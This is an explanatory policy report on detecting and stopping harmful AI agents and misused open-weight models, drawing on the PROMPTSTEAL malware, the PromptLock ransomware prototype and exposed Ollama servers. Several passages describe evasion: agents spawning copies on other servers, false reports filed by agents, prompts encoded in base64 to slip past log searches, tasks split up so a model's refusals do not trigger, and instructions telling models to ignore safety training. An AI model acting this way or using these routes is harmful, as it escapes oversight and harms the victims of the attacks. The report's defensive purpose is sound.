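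The host may be able to fill in a field that the victim has to leave blank. It bills the software company, so it can phone the operator, who may be horrified and can stop the agent immediately. A one-way feed would miss the host's information. Knowing which model the agent uses would help less, although the model's developer could cut off the operator's access if the operator did not answer. The victim should leave the model field blank rather than guess from the agent's style, because a wrong guess would waste time.

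The behaviour field would help the host look for a second server, but on its own it would also match harmless programs. The confidence field should separate the judgement that access was unauthorised from the judgement that an AI agent was responsible, as the invented entry does. The host can act on unauthorised access whether or not an AI is responsible. Knowing that an agent is responsible changes the next step, because the agent may have started copies elsewhere or left instructions that a new copy will follow.

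The right expiry date depends on how much harm a mistake would do. An address that stays on the feed for a month will probably cause trouble for an innocent customer, while one that expires after an hour may disappear before a small host's only administrator sees it. A day is a reasonable compromise for a rented server but far too long for a sandbox. Whoever posted the entry could renew it as long as the activity continued.

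A contact is necessary because feeds can contain deliberately false reports. A criminal, or an agent pursuing a goal, could report a competitor's server to get it taken offline. In September, Euronews' *Got a rogue AI?* (2026) covered a hotline that encourages agents to report one another. Such reports could reveal misbehaviour early, since other agents may see it before any person does. But an agent can misread a situation or be instructed to file a false report, so a host should treat such a tip as a reason to inspect a server, not to suspend it.

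### How a host could tell a harmful agent from a lawful one

Companies pay for security tests in which an agent tries leaked passwords on their login pages. To the host, such a test may look exactly like the attack on the freight companies, because the server makes the same kind of connections at the same speed and encryption hides most of the content. Even a perfect description of the behaviour could not distinguish the two, because the difference is whether the target agreed.

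The feed entry should therefore also include a field in which the target states that it did not authorise the activity. The freight company can say this with certainty about its own systems. If the host's customer says it was running an authorised test, the host can ask for the written permission that professional testers normally have. A tester who has mistyped an address will usually discover the mistake at this point.

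In this example, the software company's agent is causing harm, though nobody hijacked the company's account and the company did not intend to attack anyone. It is therefore neither the kind of victim nor the kind of culprit that abuse desks are used to. The usual notice period would be too long while the agent is active, but terminating the account might destroy the evidence needed to find copies of the agent.

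A better first step would be to block the server's connections to the freight company, save a copy of the machine where the law allows it, and call the customer. A lawful tester would lose access to one target for about an hour. If the server moved on to another victim, or the customer did not answer, the host could cut off all outgoing connections. An agent with other machines could continue from those, so the host should also send any related addresses it finds to the feed.

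This procedure assumes a host that has somebody on duty and takes warnings seriously, if only because the sender has leverage like Spamhaus's.

### Which channel could carry the warning

The entry needs little new technology. STIX, the common language for threat information, already has fields for confidence and for the time when an indicator stops being valid. It also allows extensions, which could record the model, the agent's operator and the target's statement. The US government's Automated Indicator Sharing programme could deliver the entry to hosts that subscribe. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement covers model autonomy, but anything sent through the forum would reach only its members.

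SAFE has a more suitable membership but no live feed. It could still agree on the fields for each entry, keep a list of contacts at each member, and record which reporters have been reliable. An existing publisher of threat feeds would be better at distributing the entries, because hosts already load its lists and it already knows how to remove mistakes. For the same reason, adding a label for agents to an existing feed would probably reach more readers than starting a new feed only for agents.

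The proposed exchange could help when an agent uses the same server for several hours or days and its victim notices the attack. The application that OpenAI's agents used as a base in July would have fit this description, although the victim was still working out what was happening at the time. The exchange would do little against an agent using a sandbox that exists for four minutes. In that case, the only practical warning would come from the cloud company itself, based on the customer's pattern of starting and deleting machines.

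### Identifiers for agents

Some of this work would be easier if agents had identifiers. Alan Chan, who co-wrote the paper on incident analysis, proposed this with colleagues in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024). Each identifier would belong to a particular instance of an AI system, such as one agent working on one task, rather than to the model as a whole. Anyone dealing with the agent could use the identifier to look up information about it, which might include past incidents or safety certificates. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), by Chan and other colleagues, added ways to tie an agent's actions to a legally responsible person or company, and systems through which others could report harm and have it undone.

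In the freight case, the agent could have presented an identifier when it rented the server and again when it logged in. The freight company would then have found the software company's emergency number within minutes. It could have called the operator without waiting for the host, and the operator could have stopped all the agent's copies, including any at other hosts. A digital signature would make the identifier hard to forge, because only someone with the operator's secret key could sign it.

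Members of the Open Secure AI Alliance are already building identity tools. Okta is developing examples of how agents can prove their identity to business applications, and HPE works on identities for individual programs in a data centre. These tools mainly help a company recognise agents that it has chosen to let in. A hosting provider needs to identify strangers' agents, which would require an identifier that many unrelated companies accept.

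Identifiers depend on the operator's cooperation. A criminal can leave the identifier out and rent the server through a web form, like any human customer. An attacker who steals an operator's key can make their own agent look like that operator's. An agent that takes over another customer's application, as OpenAI's agents did, would appear to the host under that customer's name.

A host might treat a missing identifier as suspicious, but this works only once nearly all lawful agents have one. Suppose a host's customers run 1,000 agents, of which 10 are harmful and carry no identifier. If 30% of the 990 lawful agents carry one, 693 do not, and only about 1.4% of the agents without an identifier are harmful. If 99% of the lawful agents carry one, about 10 do not, and about half of the agents without an identifier are harmful. The host would also have to know which programs are agents, and the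 operators of harmful agents have no reason to tell it.

Hosts could encourage adoption by giving identified agents higher limits, such as on how many sandboxes they may start per hour. This would limit the damage unidentified agents could do, even if the host could not tell which were harmful. It would also burden hobbyists and researchers who have good reasons to stay anonymous. An agent that runs on open weights on an unmonitored machine may have no developer who could revoke its access and no operator who would respond when contacted.

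## Models that run outside any developer's platform

A developer that serves its own model can read a suspicious request, ban the account that sent it and revoke the account's key. It can do none of this once somebody downloads the model's files and runs them elsewhere, and it has no indicators to share because it doesn't know the misuse is happening. Sometimes another company serves the model and can see the requests, and sometimes only the attacker can. Two programs from the summer of 2025 illustrate these two cases.

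### A spying tool that called Hugging Face

On 10 July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, learned of emails to government bodies that seemed to come from a ministry official. The attachment contained a program disguised as a PDF document. CERT-UA named it LAMEHUG and linked it with moderate confidence to the hacking group APT28, according to the AI Incident Database's *UAC-0001 cyberattacks on the security and defense sector* (2025), an English version of the advisory. Google Threat Intelligence Group, which calls the program PROMPTSTEAL, regards APT28 as backed by the Russian government. The program was the first malware Google's team had seen query a language model in a live operation.

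Most spying programs contain the commands they will run, but PROMPTSTEAL contained requests in English for a language model to write them. It used Hugging Face's service for running models to send these requests to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. One request was for Windows commands to gather details of the computer and its network, and another was for commands to copy office documents, PDFs and text files into a single folder. PROMPTSTEAL ran the resulting commands without checking them and uploaded the results to the attackers. Some versions were disguised as image generators, and Cato Networks (2025) found that these called a real image model while they copied the victim's files.

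Alibaba saw none of this, because it had published the model's files but played no part in running them here. Hugging Face received every request. According to Wiz's *The emerging use of malware invoking AI*, services in this position probably kept logs and could have cut the malware off. Because the wording of the requests never changed, Hugging Face could also have searched its logs for them. But PROMPTSTEAL encoded them in base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits, so a search for the English words would have missed them. Nebius, a cloud company, may also have seen some of the traffic. Its name appears in the web address for the image requests, which suggests that Hugging Face passed them on.

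It is unclear how well revoking credentials would have worked. Cato Networks counted about 270 access tokens, which work like API keys, and Google thinks the attackers probably stole the ones they used. Fishbein (2026), in *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference*, says it is unclear whether the malware carried a token or registered for one as it ran. If it carried 270 stolen tokens, Hugging Face could have revoked them all as soon as someone sent it a copy of the malware. But if the malware could open new accounts, which need only an email address, revoking tokens would have achieved little.

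Neither CERT-UA nor Google reports what Hugging Face did. Google says it made its discovery in June, some weeks before CERT-UA heard about the emails, but does not say whether it warned Ukraine or Hugging Face in the meantime.

Cutting off the model would have been only a modest setback for the attackers. As Wiz observes, they could have written the commands into the program in advance, which would have been more reliable. They ran their control servers on legitimate machines they had hijacked, so a host that investigated one would have found that its owner was a victim.

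### A ransomware prototype with its own model

In late August 2025 the security firm ESET (2025) announced that it had found the first known AI-powered ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment. ESET named it PromptLock. Someone had uploaded it to VirusTotal, a site that checks files for malware. Two days later ESET learned that PromptLock was a research prototype from New York University, according to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*.

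*Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) describes a ransomware program the researchers built that contains only prompts and the software to run the code a model returns. The model writes code to list the victim's files, picks out the sensitive ones, decides whether to steal, encrypt or destroy them, and composes a ransom note. The researchers tested the program 30 times on three kinds of machine, and no two pieces of generated code were identical. ESET published the hashes of seven samples. These hashes identify the program holding the prompts but not the code that does the damage.

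The researchers used gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models from OpenAI, partly because a hosted service would have blocked their requests and revoked their API key. They ran the models with Ollama, a free program that runs models on the user's own hardware, so neither OpenAI nor any company serving the models received the requests.

The researchers ran the model on a separate machine with two graphics processors, connected to the test computers over a local network, although ESET described the model as running locally. The model's files take up many gigabytes, too much to copy onto a victim's computer unnoticed. ESET told The Hacker News (2025) that a real attacker could connect the victim's network to a distant server running the model.

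The malware has to contain that server's address, which makes the address as useful an indicator as the Gemini key inside PROMPTFLUX. A security firm with a copy of the malware can extract the address, and the company that rents out the server can switch the server off. Every infected machine that depends on it then stops getting new code. An attacker could prepare for this with a list of spare servers. The traffic is hard to notice because it is so light, staying below 30 kilobytes a second in the researchers' test. The researchers suggest that companies allow connections only to AI services they trust, and plant decoy files that no legitimate program would open.

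OpenAI had trained the models to refuse harmful requests, and this safeguard remains in the weights when others run them. When the prototype asked for code to display the contents of sensitive files, the larger model refused so often that this step succeeded in only 10% to 40% of runs, depending on the machine. The smaller model refused much less often, and the step succeeded in at least 90% of runs. The refusals did not stop the attack, because the prototype could encrypt files without reading them. It also gave the model one innocent-looking task at a time. Anyone who has the weights can also retrain a model to refuse less.

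### Who can see what

The table covers four places where a model might run outside its developer's platform. It also covers stolen weights, which could run in any of them. The entries are inferences from how these services work. All rows except the first are based on the assumption that the attacker's tools run on the same machine as the model.

| Setting | Sees requests | Sees payment | Sees computing load | Sees outgoing traffic | Could send or receive an indicator |
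|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another company serves open weights | That company | That company, unless access is free | That company | The network where the attacker's tools run | The serving company, much as a developer would |
| Rented server | The customer; the host only if it inspects the machine | The host or its reseller | The host | The host | The host |
| User's own machine | The user | Nobody after the hardware is bought | The user | The internet provider | The internet provider; victims |
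| Hijacked machine | The attacker; the owner if the machine keeps logs | The owner, who pays the bill | The owner; the host if the machine is rented | The host or internet provider | The owner, host or internet provider |
| Stolen weights | As in the setting where they run | As above | As above | As above | Also the original developer, if it knows of the theft |

A developer whose weights have been stolen has a strong motive to warn others, and it could send hashes of the stolen files to cloud companies. The hashes would be of limited use, because cloud companies do not normally search their customers' disks, and people routinely compress models to fit cheaper hardware, which changes every hash. The developer would have a better chance of finding the model if the thief offered it to the public, because the developer could then send the service test questions and compare the answers with its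 own model's.

PROMPTSTEAL belongs in the first row. The prototype fits the third row, but a criminal who copied it would more likely rent or hijack a server.

### How many open servers there are

Attackers may be able to hijack a model server without breaking in. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, but many owners change a single setting so that they can reach the model from another device. If they add no password or firewall, anyone on the internet can use the model.

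*Silent Brothers*, a study by SentinelLABS (the research arm of the security firm SentinelOne) with the internet-scanning company Censys, recorded 175,108 such servers in 130 countries over 293 days. The Hacker News (2026) reported in January that a little over 30% of them were in China.

The total number of servers overstates how many an attacker could rely on. The scans found 36% of the servers only once, while about 23,000 appeared more than 100 times and accounted for most of the observations. A smaller group of about 5,000 was available 87% of the time on average. Nearly half of all servers advertised that their models could call tools, which may let a stranger act on other systems as well as generate text. At least 201 had standard instructions telling the model to ignore its safety training.

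These figures measure exposure, and SentinelLABS did not count how many of the servers criminals had used. Home internet addresses change, so the survey may have counted some machines more than once. A careful criminal would protect a server with a password, and the survey would have missed any server protected that way.

The number of exposed Ollama servers appears to have grown since then. The security firm Cyera estimated in May 2026 that about 300,000 were exposed, according to the technology writer NewMaxx (2026). That is well above the total SentinelLABS accumulated over nearly ten months, but the two firms may have counted differently, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

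There is also some evidence of actual misuse. Fishbein, of the security firm Intezer, describes an operation called Bizarre Bazaar that sells subscriptions to a gateway built on other people's Ollama servers. She and a colleague scanned about 4,500 machines running eleven kinds of self-hosted AI software. On 14 of them, the names of installed models matched an automated attack from March and April 2026. Some open servers also passed requests to commercial models using their owners' keys, so the developers of those models would still see the requests.

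### The British notice of November 2026

On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. Its *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* concerns "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets a model run hacking tools and choose what to try next. According to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the NCSC attributed the falling cost of attacks largely to these frameworks, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

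Those two sources of model access need different responses, because a developer can still see requests that come through a reseller but can't see any of an attack that uses an open model on the attacker's own server. Martin's account doesn't give figures for how many attacks there were or what share used open models, so the notice is good evidence that attackers use them but doesn't show much about how many such attacks developers can no longer see.

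The agency also found that the frameworks search exhaustively and make a lot of noise, so they are easy to detect for now. It warned that future versions might be quieter. The noise helps hosts because a server that tries the same weakness on 5,000 addresses looks much the same on the network whether Claude, Qwen or a human controls it. But many of these frameworks were written for professional testers, so recognising one does not prove that an attack is under way.

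### An agent with nobody behind it

In the freight example, the host's best option was to phone the software company. Suppose instead that the company had gone out of business and left its agent running on a rented server, using an open-weight model. The host would have no company to contact, and no developer could revoke the agent's access to the model.

The freight company's feed entry would still be useful, because the host can check the entry's address and times against its own traffic records and then block the server's connections without knowing which model is involved.

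An agent without an operator also depends on services that someone must pay for. When the defunct company's card expires, the host's billing system will automatically suspend the server, even if nobody has realised that an agent is running on it. If the agent registered a domain, that will eventually lapse. This limit would not apply to an agent that could earn or steal money, or to one that ran on hijacked machines.

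Suspending the server named in the complaint may not be enough. If the model runs on a second machine, as it did in the New York prototype, other copies of the agent may still be using it. An agent usually queries its model before each step, so the first server's traffic records should show steady traffic to and from the second. The first server's host can pass the second machine's address to the company that rents it out. That company should investigate before switching anything off, because the machine may belong to an innocent owner with an open Ollama server or to a company that serves models to thousands of customers.

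Hosting providers can detect a few signs of misuse before anyone complains. Heavy use of graphics processors is almost worthless as evidence, because customers rent them for that purpose. Thousands of failed logins at unrelated companies are much better evidence. Hosts can also scan their own networks for open model servers and tell the owners.

The host loses the early warning that a developer can get from reading requests, so if the victim doesn't notice the misuse for a week, the host may not either.

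Exposed servers on home connections are the hardest to deal with. A cloud company can disable a machine or isolate it from the network, but SentinelLABS notes that these options often don't exist for a home computer. An internet provider could cut off the connection, but that would disconnect everyone in the household. Many exposed servers are in homes. In one classification, 56% were on fixed-line telecoms networks, which include home broadband. In another, 32% were on telecoms and residential networks and another 32% were with the largest cloud companies. SentinelLABS could not classify 16% to 19% of the servers, so a victim might not know where to send a complaint.

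### Checking who rents a server

Governments could require companies to verify the identity of customers who rent computing power, as the US Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 for foreign customers of American cloud companies. Verification would give a provider's abuse team someone to contact and make it harder for a banned customer to return under a new email address. It would be most useful against attackers who rent servers for a few hours and then abandon them.

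Some proposals would check only customers who rent enough computing power to train a large model, which would miss most of the cases here. The smaller model in the ransomware prototype is a file of about 14 gigabytes, and the larger one ran on a single machine. A rule that covered customers running models this small would also have to cover many ordinary rentals.

A small server may rent for only a few dollars a month, so checking a customer's identity could use up the first month's income. Small hosts would also have to store copies of passports, which thieves would want. Dissidents and journalists sometimes have good reasons to rent a server anonymously. Checks that become stricter for larger orders would reduce these problems. A customer with one small website might need only a working payment card, while someone who wanted several graphics processors, or fifty new machines in an hour,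 would have to prove who they were.

Determined attackers would still find ways around identity checks. Fishbein describes services that take cryptocurrency without asking for identification and then pay for an account at an AI company. A server reseller could do the same. Identity checks also wouldn't stop attackers from running models on hijacked machines, whose real owners would pass the checks, or on hardware at home.

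### Reporting by companies that serve open models

Companies that run open models for others can see the requests, so they could ban accounts, share indicators and publish threat reports, as OpenAI and Anthropic do for their own models. In PROMPTSTEAL's case, this would have filled most of the gap left by Alibaba's absence.

Many of these companies offer free access, which makes a payment record less likely. Fishbein found one free account that allowed about a million tokens a day on some models (tokens are the fragments of text by which AI services measure usage). The ransomware prototype used about 23,000 tokens per complete attack, so that allowance would cover roughly 43 attacks a day. A company that gives access away has little money for investigators, and it might stop offering free access if it had to monitor every request.

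A narrower duty would cost less and intrude less on customers. When a security firm finds malware that contains a prompt or a key, it could send both to the company serving the model, which would search for the exact text and revoke the key. Nobody would have to read unrelated conversations. Security firms can already find such material in bulk. SentinelLABS's *LLM-Enabled Malware In the Wild* reports finding over 7,000 files containing more than 6,000 different AI keys in a year of VirusTotal uploads. SentinelLABS also found previously unidentified malware by searching for prompts.

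Fishbein and her colleague collected 647 keys for AI services from files on VirusTotal and found that about 99.5% no longer worked. She thinks AI companies probably scan the site for their own keys and cancel any they find. Many of the files were old, though, so some keys had presumably expired or their owners had replaced them. If she is right, this is one of the few ways an indicator leads to action without a complaint, a meeting or a membership agreement.

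A reporting duty should not cover people who run a model only for themselves. When Hugging Face analysed the July 2026 intrusion with GLM-5.2 on its own servers, the attackers' data and the credentials in it never left the company, according to SecurityBrief UK. A hospital might also choose an open model to keep its data in-house. Criminals would ignore a rule that required users to send their prompts to an outside monitor, while Hugging Face and the hospital would lose much of the benefit of running the model themselves.

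Restricting new open models would affect those users too, and would not remove copies people have already downloaded. Closing exposed servers is a more modest remedy, but it costs little and takes nothing away from lawful users. Cloud companies could warn a customer whose model server accepts requests from strangers, and block outside access if the customer doesn't respond. Owners who leave a server open on purpose, for a class or a public demonstration, could ask for an exception.
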